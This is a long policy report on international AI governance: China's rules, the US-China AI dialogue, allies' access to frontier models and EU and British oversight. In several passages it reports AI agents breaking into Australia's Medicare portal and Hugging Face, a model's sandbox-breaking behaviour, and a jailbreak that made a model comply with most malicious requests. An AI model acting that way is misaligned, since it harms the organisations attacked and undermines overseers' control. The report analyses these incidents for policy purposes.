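China strictly regulates what chatbots tell the public. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the Chinese public a service that could influence opinion. An accompanying standard requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should not answer. Much of the testing concerns political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy.

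The rules apply only to services that a company offers to the public in mainland China, and they exempt models that a company develops or uses internally. OpenAI's agent was running internally when it broke into Australia's Medicare portal, so the rules might not cover a Chinese agent that did the same thing before its developer released it. They also don't cover foreigners who download a Chinese model's weights.

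China's regulators have begun to discuss the more serious dangers of AI. Their AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, covers loss of control and help with biological or nuclear weapons. But the framework is only guidance, and companies do not have to publish tests for these abilities. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, gave DeepSeek and Zhipu an F for safety in July 2025. No American company scored above a C+, and the grades depend heavily on what companies disclose, which is partly a matter of differing customs.

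Tests of the models themselves are more worrying. In September 2025 CAISI, the American testing office, found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of clearly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. CAISI is not a neutral judge, because it belongs to the department that runs export controls, but anyone can repeat the test on DeepSeek's model because its weights are public.

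China has one advantage over the United States in that its network operators have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours since November 2025. It is less clear whether a laboratory would have to report that its own AI agent had broken into someone else's computers.

### The dialogue with two names

American and Chinese officials first discussed AI as part of their trade negotiations in September 2026, at talks in New York. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the discussion, according to CCTV, China's state broadcaster. At their summit in Washington a few days later, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

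Chinese statements call the talks between the two countries the "China-US AI Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House calls them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and says both leaders agreed to use Trump's preferred term. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", and kept using "artificial intelligence".

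The White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share, according to the Greek technology publication InfoCom. On 10 November Bessent said the two governments "are establishing" the channel, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A week later they still had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported.

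In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, set out what Beijing might want. It suggested that China and the United States agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then set deadlines for reporting incidents and consequences for failing to report them. It also called for more countries to have a say. These terms are more demanding than the arrangement the leaders announced.

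The channel could help if an accident looked like an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks how either government would convince the other that an agent's intrusion into sensitive infrastructure was not deliberate. In June, OpenAI's agent entered an Australian health ministry's website, and OpenAI took weeks to record the break-in and weeks more to tell the victim. If the website had been Chinese, the US government might have had nothing to report for most of that time, even with a good telephone line to Beijing.

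Even a quick explanation might not persuade China, because state hackers can use commercial models as cover. American officials would probably have to share the agent's records, which OpenAI might not want a foreign government to see. Requiring developers to report such incidents to their own government would therefore improve the channel more than a better-equipped office at either end.

### What happened in November

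Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). According to China's account, both sides promised more cooperation on AI. CNA noted that the account did not mention chips.

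Bessent described the most specific result, telling CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He also said that AI should not act alone in "major military actions", which is a weaker promise. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. In 2024 Xi and President Biden had agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement covers fewer decisions, but the White House put it in writing.

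An unwritten promise may be hard to keep in a war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. Commanders under pressure to decide quickly could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer who approved fifty targets in a minute would be "involved" in each decision but probably wouldn't control them.

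Trump has described the understanding in ways that are hard to reconcile. He told reporters that he and Xi would introduce certain AI safety measures together, according to the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty. At the summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he had rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

The officials' dialogue promised for November was separate from the leaders' meeting. According to Taiwan's United Daily News, the two governments had scheduled it for 27 November as part of their trade consultations. Neither government appears to have announced that it took place or produced any result. It may have happened quietly, or the dispute over chips may have delayed it. Including the dialogue in the trade talks means it involves senior officials with direct access to their leaders, but also makes it easy to postpone when those talks go badly. The trade truce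 expires on 10 January 2027.

Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks an arms-control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". A working incident channel would need much less trust, since neither China nor the United States would have to slow its research or open its laboratories.

### Russia

Russia is under an American arms embargo and cannot lawfully buy advanced American chips. President Vladimir Putin said in November 2025 that Russia must not depend critically on foreign AI systems, and more recently that Russian developers can compete internationally. He offered little evidence for the second claim, and Russia has little of the computing power needed to train a frontier model. The Kremlin official Maxim Oreshkin signed the WAICO agreement for Russia, which suggests that in practice Russia expects to work with China.

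## How could other countries secure access to frontier AI?

Suppose a French power company wants the best AI model for finding flaws in its software, and wants to be sure it will still have access next year. Its government could seek a promise of access from the US government, or deter a cut-off by controlling something the US needs. It could also build a model with other countries, or rely on open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they have been downloaded. Only a promise or an open-weight model is likely to help the company within a year.

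### Who got into Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme, is the nearest thing to promised access so far. In early April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 partners Claude Mythos Preview, a model it thought too dangerous to release publicly. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia but no organisation from the European Union, according to ECO's *Meses depois do lançamento, Anthropic disponibiliza Mythos à União Europeia* (2026). By June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

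On 2 June, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model. Most provide critical infrastructure, and many maintain software that other organisations rely on. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. An attack on a national power company might affect nearly that many, but an attack on a town hospital would not.

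Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic worked with the US government on expanding access to the model and declined to name the new groups. TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, citing the Financial Times, listed 14 countries friendly to the United States, including France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea.

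The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, took more than three months to get access to Anthropic's Mythos. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered access in late May after lobbying from the EU, and that the two sides then argued over its type and scope. The June order complicated the talks further. Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the European Commission was still negotiating in early July and had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September but did not get the newer Mythos 5.1.

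Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey give a different account in *Access is Not Safety*, a post on Uppsala University's website. They write that ENISA gained access to Mythos 5 on 2 June, which cannot be right because Anthropic released the model a week later.

Britain's AISI had tested the original Mythos but did not receive 5.1 either, which worried British security officials. It regained access in November, when it tested the model underlying Mythos 5.2 before release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The US government did not publicly order either change, so Anthropic may have made both decisions itself.

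Getting access has since become easier. Organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2 through an expanded verification programme. Companies that subscribe to Claude Enterprise can use the model to scan their code without joining the programme, which may be the French power company's simplest way to get access. On 30 November Anthropic also offered the model to verified security teams in the American public sector (Anthropic, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026).

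A foreign user's access depends on both Anthropic and the Commerce Department. Anthropic can decline to share a version of a model, and the department can still withdraw access when it sees fit. A promise from the US government would restrain only the department.

### What Washington could promise

CEPA, a Washington think tank, has asked for such a promise more than once. Its *Tech 2030*, a plan for transatlantic cooperation, proposed that the United States and Europe agree on AI export controls so that Europeans could trust Washington not to pull a "kill switch". In October 2026 Reiners urged the administration to guarantee access to American AI technology, arguing that fear of a cut-off undermines its own plan to unite allies around American AI against China.

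A guarantee needs conditions, since no American government would promise to keep supplying a partner that passed chips to the Chinese army. Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, suggests rules for trusted partners that keep to agreed security standards:

- Washington could cut them off only for listed reasons, such as evading sanctions, diverting technology or stealing model weights.
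- It would normally give notice, name the law it was using and allow time to fix the problem.
- It would try lesser steps first, such as slower service, and keep AI systems running for essential services such as health care.
- If it was worried about a model's abilities and not about a particular customer, it would have to justify the breadth of the restriction and choose the narrowest one that worked.

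The last rule addresses what went wrong in June, when the Commerce Department restricted access for every foreigner because of one jailbreak. But Chavez also allows a faster procedure for emergencies. The officials who gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply would surely have called the jailbreak an emergency, so the promise would offer little protection unless it defined "emergency" strictly.

The simplest legal form would be a licence exception, under which Commerce exempts named countries or organisations from an export restriction in advance. The G7's idea of "trusted partners" would probably have worked this way. Commerce could write an exception within months and at almost no expense, though partners would have to pay for the security measures it required. Commerce could also cancel the exception almost immediately, since existing rules let it revoke a licence "in whole or in part,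 without notice".

Chavez thinks the main weakness is that American export and sanctions laws stay in force until Congress repeals them, while a new president can immediately drop a predecessor's promise to limit their use. American officials have called their promise of chips to the United Arab Emirates "ironclad", but no statute backs it. Chavez would first write limits on the use of these laws into individual deals under the American AI exports programme, then ask Congress to make the limits law once they had proved workable. Even without a law, breaking a public promise would embarrass the government.

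A treaty would take longer still, because two-thirds of the Senate must approve it. Presidents have also left treaties without asking the Senate, as George W. Bush did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and Donald Trump did with the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. However, both treaties required six months' notice, and both presidents gave it. Six months' notice would give a hospital time to choose and test another model, so other countries may find it more useful to ask for notice than for permanent access.

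GPS is the strongest precedent in Chavez's article. The US government stopped deliberately degrading the civilian signal in 2000, and in 2007 it committed to building future satellites without the ability to degrade it. The equivalent for AI would be to store a copy of a model's weights where the US government could not reach it. Microsoft does something similar with its cloud software, keeping a copy of the code in Switzerland for European partners to use if Microsoft has to stop service. Anthropic would be far more reluctant to do this with Mythos, because anyone who stole the copy would have the whole model.

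A promise from an American company cannot replace one from the US government, because the company has to obey the government's orders. Microsoft told the British parliament that the International Criminal Court had decided to disconnect Karim Khan, the prosecutor who lost his email. Reporters then found that Microsoft had warned the court to cut him off or lose the service entirely. Chavez reports that Microsoft has corrected its evidence.

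### Second-best technology for allies

Even a reliable promise might not cover the best models. The Straits Times expects a hierarchy in which America keeps the strongest AI for itself, gives allies the next best and sells a weakened version to everyone else. It compares this with fighter aircraft, where America kept the F-22 and sold its allies the F-35.

Congress banned exports of the F-22 in the late 1990s, and Japan, which had hoped to buy it, ordered the F-35 instead. Allied air forces got an excellent aircraft, but they rely on the United States for its software and spare parts. CSIS's *The Transatlantic Tech Clash* reports that by 2025 rumours that Washington could disable the aircraft remotely were widespread in Europe. The F-35 shows that allies will accept second-best technology if it is good enough, but buying it does not free them from dependence on the United States.

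ENISA was in much the same position in September 2026, when it had Mythos 5 while Anthropic's chosen partners could get Mythos 5.1. But an air force can fly the same aircraft for thirty years, whereas Anthropic replaced Mythos 5 within three months and Mythos 5.1 about two months later. A promise of access therefore needs to cover how soon allies will get each new version.

### Could Europe withhold ASML's machines?

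Allies could instead try to make a cut-off too damaging for the United States. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits on advanced chips. South Korean companies dominate production of the memory for AI chips, and Japanese companies make much of the other equipment in chip factories. In *How Europe must respond to America's AI warning shot*, Dada proposes that the countries that control these supplies form a coalition and negotiate for access together. She considers any single piece of leverage fragile, because new technology can make it redundant and the United States may be strong enough to ignore it.

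The Netherlands would find it difficult to carry out a threat to stop selling ASML's chipmaking machines, because most of America's AI chips come from TSMC's factories in Taiwan. A ban on sales to American companies would barely affect America's supply of these chips. Extending the ban to TSMC would hurt Taiwan and eventually reduce the supply of chips to European data centres too.

The ban would also take effect slowly. TSMC already has many of the machines and would keep using them, though it would need ASML's parts and engineers to maintain them, so Nvidia might not run short of chips for months. By contrast, Anthropic's foreign customers lost access to Mythos the same evening in June.

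Washington could also retaliate, because ASML makes the light source for these machines in San Diego. If the US government blocked exports of that part, ASML could not build new machines for anybody and would lose most of its sales.

Finally, European governments would have to agree. A threat that 27 governments must first debate would do little to deter a president who acts within hours. The Atlantic Council's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* describes European governments as divided over China and argues that they need a more unified approach to export controls before they can make full use of companies like ASML.

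A threat to cut off America's chip supply is not very credible. Europe has a better bargaining position over ASML's sales to China. The United States wants the Dutch to restrict these sales further, but they can refuse without breaking any contract or harming Taiwan, and refusing would earn ASML money. France used similar leverage to obtain its informal assurances over Pax Silica. Next time, Europeans could offer stricter controls on ASML in exchange for guaranteed access to models. But many European governments also fear Chinese technology, so American negotiators may expect them to tighten the controls anyway.

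Turkey learned that making parts for American technology does not guarantee access to it. Turkish companies supplied hundreds of components for the F-35, and Turkey had ordered about a hundred of the jets. In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey from the programme for buying a Russian air-defence system, and moved the work elsewhere over the next few years. Replacing ASML would take far longer, but the Turkish case suggests that the United States will accept considerable expense and delay when it thinks its security is at stake.

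Dada also suggests offering places to build data centres, which America lacks. European governments would provide sites, electricity and quick permits, and American companies would sign firm agreements on access to frontier AI in return. She wants Europe's share of the world's AI computing power to rise from 5 to 20 per cent in five years.

That target would be very hard to meet because the rest of the world is building too. If computing power elsewhere grew tenfold in that time, Europe's would have to grow about 47-fold to reach a 20 per cent share. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI paused a British data-centre project in April 2026, citing regulation and expensive energy. American companies would pay for most of the buildings, but Europeans would have to pay for power stations and grid connections, which many would object to.

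The agreements would have the same weakness as other company promises, since Anthropic could sign one in good faith and then receive an export order. European governments could respond by cutting off power to the American data centres. This would hurt American companies quickly but would not give Europeans a working copy of any model. Still, the threat is more believable than one involving ASML because it would affect fewer bystanders.

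### Building a model together

Countries that own a frontier model would not need anyone's permission to use it. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025) proposes that "bridge powers" build one together. These are countries with talented researchers, data and computing power, but too little of each to keep up with the frontier alone. The paper's 29 contributors include Yoshua Bengio and several researchers at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative.

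Under the plan, members would share a few large research centres instead of placing one in every country. They would contribute money, computing power, data or staff, and in return receive rights to use the project's AI models. Governments would supervise the project, but its managers would make daily decisions without waiting for every member to agree. Abecassis and colleagues cite Airbus and CERN, the European physics laboratory, as precedents.

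Pooling resources to train a model makes economic sense because training costs the same however many people later use the model. Ten countries that each trained their own would pay that cost ten times. The cost of running a model grows with the number of users, so pooling saves much less on that.

The bridge powers have far less computing power than the United States. According to the blueprint, in October 2025 the United States had the equivalent of about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, China had 231,000, and the other G7 countries had 79,000 combined. The American total is nearly 14 times that of the other G7 countries. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, who contributed to the blueprint, put Europe at about a tenth of the American level and expect a substantial gap to last through 2030.

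Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey do, however, see a way to combine data centres and power supplies across Europe. Developers used to need all the chips for a training run in one place, and no European site could supply enough electricity for that. Distributed training lets data centres in different countries work on the same run by training separately and exchanging results periodically. Swedish hydropower and French nuclear power could then support the training of one model. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown the newer techniques working at the scale of the largest frontier models.

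The blueprint's talent figure is weaker evidence of available talent than it looks. Abecassis and colleagues report that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or currently work in, countries other than the United States and China. A French researcher who has spent fifteen years in California would count, so the figure measures how many people a partnership might approach, not how many would move. Citations are also a poor guide to who can keep 100,000 chips working on one training run.

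### Can the bridge powers afford it?

Abecassis and colleagues project these costs for the leading company in each year:

| Cost in billions of dollars | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| One computing cluster | 3.0 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

The projected cost of a training run starts from an estimate of $480 million for xAI's Grok 4, which covers hardware and electricity but not staff, and grows by a factor of 2.4 each year. The projected cost of a cluster starts from $3 billion and grows by a factor of 1.9 each year. On these numbers the plan is affordable, since ten countries sharing the cost of a $20.6 billion cluster would pay about $2 billion each.

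The real cost could be far higher. The blueprint notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected training runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026, four to nine times the blueprint's own figure for that year. If he was right and costs keep growing at the same rate, a leading run in 2028 will cost roughly $29 billion to $58 billion. Abecassis and colleagues warn that the data behind their projections have significant limitations, and the projections are hard to check against 2026 models because companies seldom publish what their newest models cost to train.

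One successful training run would not be enough either. Developers run many experiments before each model, then start on the next one. Meta plans about $125 billion in capital spending this year, for data centres and other infrastructure as well as chips. That is six times the blueprint's figure for a whole cluster in 2028, and Meta has still had trouble keeping up. Abecassis and colleagues reply that Meta also lacked enough top researchers, and that DeepSeek came close to the frontier with far less money. This is a reasonable argument for trying, but it makes the project depend on finding cheaper methods before richer competitors do.

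Europe could train a large AI model on a supercomputer it already has. JUPITER, in Germany, has 24,000 processors. If each performed like an H100 in a real training run, they would take about four months to do 10^26 calculations, the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. Scientists would have to give up the machine for those four months. One of the EU's planned "gigafactories", with 100,000 chips of that speed, would need about a month. The largest training runs today probably use well over 10^26 calculations.

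The blueprint depends on having five gigafactories by 2027, but The Decoder's *China eyes export curbs on its top AI models* reports that the EU's planned data centres are behind schedule. They would also use mostly American chips, so the US government could stop the project from expanding before it had produced anything. If each chip costs about $40,000, the 500,000 chips for five gigafactories would cost $20 billion, excluding buildings and power. The EU's €20 billion fund would cover little more than the chips.

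International projects can be slow. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor that the blueprint cites as a precedent, is about a decade behind schedule. SWP (2026), a German research institute, estimates that reducing Europe's overall dependence on the United States will take five to ten years of higher spending, and that Europe will have a weaker bargaining position in the meantime. The Straits Times warns governments against steering investment at all, and suggests they provide cheaper energy, faster planning decisions and looser rules instead.

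Britain's nuclear programme is the best argument for trying to build frontier AI domestically anyway. America and Britain agreed in 1943 to work on the atomic bomb together. In 1946 Congress passed a law that ended the cooperation, though most of its members did not know about the agreement, which was secret. Britain then built its own weapons and tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. In 1958 the two governments signed a new agreement to share nuclear technology, which remains in force. Once Britain could build the weapons itself, America had less to protect by refusing to share and more to gain from British research.

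A partnership might likewise win access to American models by showing that it could manage without them. But a hydrogen bomb from 1957 was still a powerful weapon ten years later, whereas a frontier model can look ordinary within a year. To keep the same kind of bargaining power, the bridge powers would have to pay every year to stay close to the frontier. They would at least gain a say in how developers train and test a model, the benefit that Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey stress most.

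### Falling back on open weights

The cheapest protection is to keep an open-weight model ready on local servers. A large company could do this within weeks if it paid for servers, staff and regular tests, but the model would usually be weaker than those its competitors rent from Anthropic or OpenAI.

Epoch AI estimates that open models lag the best closed models by about four months on average. The frontier rises by about 14 points a year on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, so a four-month lag means open models score roughly five points lower.

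Estimates of the lag vary with what researchers measure. Abecassis and colleagues give about three months for certain abilities in one passage and more than six months in another. A lag of either length would matter little to a hospital using AI to write discharge letters.

The supply of future open models is less certain than the average suggests, because many of the strongest come from China. In mid-2026 China's Commerce Ministry discussed limits on foreign access to advanced models, including open ones, with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (now Z.ai). According to The Decoder, citing a Reuters report, officials had not settled the scope of the rules, which might apply only to future models. A panel of Chinese experts had suggested simple registration for basic open-source tools, a security review for advanced technology, and either a ban on public release or a restriction to domestic use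 for the most sensitive models.

MacCarthy believes China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed (*How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, 2026). If it does, countries that rely on China's open models can keep running their existing copies, but they will fall further behind the frontier each month unless American or European developers publish open replacements.

Some licences also restrict use. Meta's, for example, forbids most military uses of Llama, so a defence ministry cannot simply adopt the model as a backup.

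### Why five points can matter more in cyber defence

An average can hide a wide gap in a particular skill. AISI estimated that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months in hacking. It also estimated that the length of hacking task models can handle doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, the closed model can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the open one can. If the closed model could do work that takes an expert two hours, the open one could do only about 43 to 67 minutes' worth. The difference may be larger, because the best closed models have since exceeded the trend.

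Defenders suffer more from such a gap than most users. If an attacker's model finds 100 flaws in the French power company's software and the company's own model finds only 95 of them, the attacker still has five ways in and could take control of the company's network.

Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.2 illustrate this. In a test with 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos rediscovered 89.6 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3 per cent. Mythos therefore missed about 190 flaws and Opus about 340. An unnamed security firm also told Anthropic that every other frontier model it had tried missed one in six of the bugs Mythos found. These figures come from the company that sells Mythos, and neither comparison specifically measures an open-weight model. But Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also found that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the results of version 5.1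 when searching for bugs, and a defender limited to Mythos 5 would be two versions behind 5.2.

The attacker may not have the best model either. Criminals who download open weights are as far behind the frontier as defenders who do the same, and the French company knows its own software better than the criminals do. The gap is most dangerous when the attacker is a state that has its own advanced model or has stolen one.

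The history of cryptography suggests that such gaps eventually close. The United States restricted exports of modern encryption after it emerged in the 1970s. In the 1990s, many American programs had a strong version for Americans and a weak one for foreigners, which used keys with only about a trillion possible values. In 1995, a French researcher broke a message encrypted with such a key in eight days by trying keys on a network of computers. Programmers outside the United States wrote strong encryption themselves, and the US government dropped most of the restrictions in 2000.

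Foreign customers had worse protection in the meantime, as they would now with only a weakened model. AI may also prove easier to control than cryptography. Anyone can use a published encryption method on an ordinary computer for decades, but a good open model needs expensive chips, and somebody has to pay to train its successor.

### What each route offers in a sudden cut-off

Chatham House says middle powers can specialise, align with a larger power, share with others or hedge, but concludes that none of these strategies gives full sovereignty. The table compares what the four routes, once in place, would do for the French power company if Washington cut off American models.

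| Route | Main cost | Time to set up | What the company would have the next morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise from Washington | Security commitments and perhaps concessions on other policies | Months for a licence exception, years for a law or treaty | Continued access or some warning, unless officials declared an emergency |
| Supplies America needs | Lost sales and American retaliation if allies carry out the threat | Months to agree on a common position, years to build data centres | No model, but a government with something to bargain with |
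| Pooled development | Tens of billions of dollars, and more for each new generation | Probably five years or more | A model that Washington could not switch off, perhaps well behind the best |
| Open weights | Servers, staff and weaker results | Weeks | A working model, on average about four months behind |

A promise of notice and an open-weight reserve would work well together. If Washington gave six months' warning and open models stayed four months behind, then by the cut-off date the company could probably download a model about as good overall as the one it was losing. The replacement would still be behind the newest models, and at the longer end of AISI's range it would be slightly worse than the old model at finding security flaws. That would be a much smaller loss than the one Anthropic's foreign customers faced in June.

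This combination depends on someone continuing to publish good open models. The bridge powers could aim to do that instead of trying to match the leading American companies. The blueprint projects a cost of about $1.1 billion for a training run of the size that was leading in 2026, compared with $2.8 billion for a leading run in 2027, and newer methods should make the older result cheaper to reproduce. If a partnership published such a model each year, the French power company would no longer have to rely on Beijing for its reserve, though it would not get the best tool for finding flaws.

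## What oversight of American models do other governments have now?

Among America's partners, only the European Union can impose serious penalties on a developer that refuses to let it inspect a model, and it has used little of that power so far. British officials test more models before release, but only because the companies let them. To judge whether a model is safe, most other governments have to rely on what developers choose to publish.

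### What the AI Act lets Brussels demand

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The European Commission's AI Office supervises these models, while national authorities supervise most other AI systems (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

The Act is strictest on models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations has such risk. That is a tenth of the threshold in America's old AI Diffusion Rule. Developers of these models must test them, reduce dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, protect the weights and report serious incidents.

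A developer does not need the Commission's permission to release a model, but it must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice also send the AI Office a safety report, normally by the time of release. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Meta still has to obey the Act, but it must find its own way to prove that it does.

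The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can start by sending a company a formal request for information, which the company is legally obliged to answer. If the company ignores the request, the Commission can send another and then impose a fine (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). It can also interview employees (AP, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, 2026).

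The Commission can evaluate the model itself if the answers are inadequate or if it suspects a systemic risk. The Scientific Panel that Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs can prompt an evaluation with a formal alert. The Commission may appoint outside experts and require access through the company's API or other technical means, including source code.

If the European Commission finds a breach or a serious risk, it can order the company to fix the problem, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can instead accept binding promises from the company. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company can appeal to the EU's courts. Anthropic reported revenue of $16.3 billion for half a year. If it earned the same in the other half, its maximum fine would be a little under $1 billion.

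A sales ban would do more damage to the company, but it would also hurt Europeans. If the Commission withdrew Fable from the market, a French hospital would lose access to the model, as it did in June. But unlike Lutnick, the Commission would have to explain its decision and defend it in court.

South Korea also has a binding law, in force since January 2026, which requires developers of the largest models to manage their risks. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

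### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission first used its new powers in the last week of August. It asked some developers of the most advanced models how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv that not every developer had received a request, because the Commission was already in close contact with some of them. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with European copyright rules.

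According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the AI Office sent the two companies requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring after their agents attacked outside organisations, because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Virkkunen described the requests at a conference in Dublin in October but did not name the companies.

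The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an AFP story, reports a total of over 30 requests on all subjects. Most presumably concerned copyright, so the number about dangerous behaviour may be small. The Commission says the requests have already made companies hand over information, but its spokesman Thomas Regnier would not give details. The Commission does not appear to have evaluated a model under the Act, ordered a correction or fined a developer.

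Four months is a short time for a regulator. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French non-profit, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". On her estimate, the Commission has until early February to set that tone.

The EU's AI Office may not have enough staff for the harder steps. It announced 38 extra people in July and now has about 125, who also deal with matters such as copyright. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, thinks that is far too few.

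Fines also carry a political risk. When the Commission fined Google €890 million in July under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". A first fine for an AI developer would probably provoke a similar reaction.

### Does the law cover an unreleased agent?

The agents that broke into Medicare and Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI, and it is disputed whether the AI Act applies there. Benifei and three other members of the European Parliament say the current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". Regnier says the Commission can enforce the rules from the testing phase onwards if a company loses control of a model and this affects the EU's internal market.

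The Act's text gives both of them some support. It excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, but the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions". A company that plans to test an agent in a sealed simulation is not planning a real-world test. If the agent gets out and attacks a real server, Regnier could argue that the test has become one, though a court might not agree.

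The Commission's position is stronger once a developer sells a model in Europe. The Act then requires the developer to manage risks continuously, and a break-in by a model from the same family is good evidence that the developer's controls are weak. The Commission's position is weakest for an experimental model that no European can buy, such as the Medicare agent.

The EU's law may already have made companies more forthcoming. OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about their July incidents before making them public, according to CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems*. Australia, which has no such law, did not hear about the Medicare break-in for nearly three months, though this was partly because OpenAI discovered it late.

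### Testing by invitation

Britain's AISI tests frontier models before release under agreements with their developers, but has no legal power to demand access to them. Developers may give it versions without the usual safeguards so that it can see what the models themselves can do. If AISI finds something alarming, it can tell the company, advise ministers and often publish the result, but it cannot delay a release or impose a fine.

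Companies agree partly because AISI is good at this and well funded. Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin, in a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, put its annual budget at nearly $90 million, compared with $15 million for its American counterpart, CAISI. Neither figure comes from a budget document. The British figure fits the £66 million a year AISI has reported for itself, or about $88 million at $1.34 to the pound. The American figure is harder to check because Congress funds CAISI through its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

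If the figures are right, Britain spends about six times as much as the United States on testing models that American companies build. Meta's planned capital spending for 2026 equals CAISI's annual budget about every hour, so both sums are tiny by the industry's standards.

AISI and CAISI belong to an international network that began in May 2024, when eleven governments agreed in Seoul to share information and research (Hemmadi, 2024, *AI safety institutes form network*). It was first called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name fits, since members mostly work on how to measure models reliably.

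In their first joint exercise, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could change the results. Llama was an easy choice because its weights are public. To test an unreleased closed model together, each institute would need the developer's permission. A second round in 2025 covered agents, including whether they leaked sensitive data or helped with fraud.

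Even close allies are only starting to combine their testing. When Britain and Canada renewed their partnership on AI security in October 2026, they promised to hold regular exchanges on frontier models' abilities and share more information, some of it through intelligence channels. They also said they would explore "coordinated evaluation activities", according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*.

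### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers usually see a model for a few weeks and know little about how the company runs it internally. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing for slower development so that safety research could catch up, and that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed the idea. Amodei also committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and ANI reports that Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

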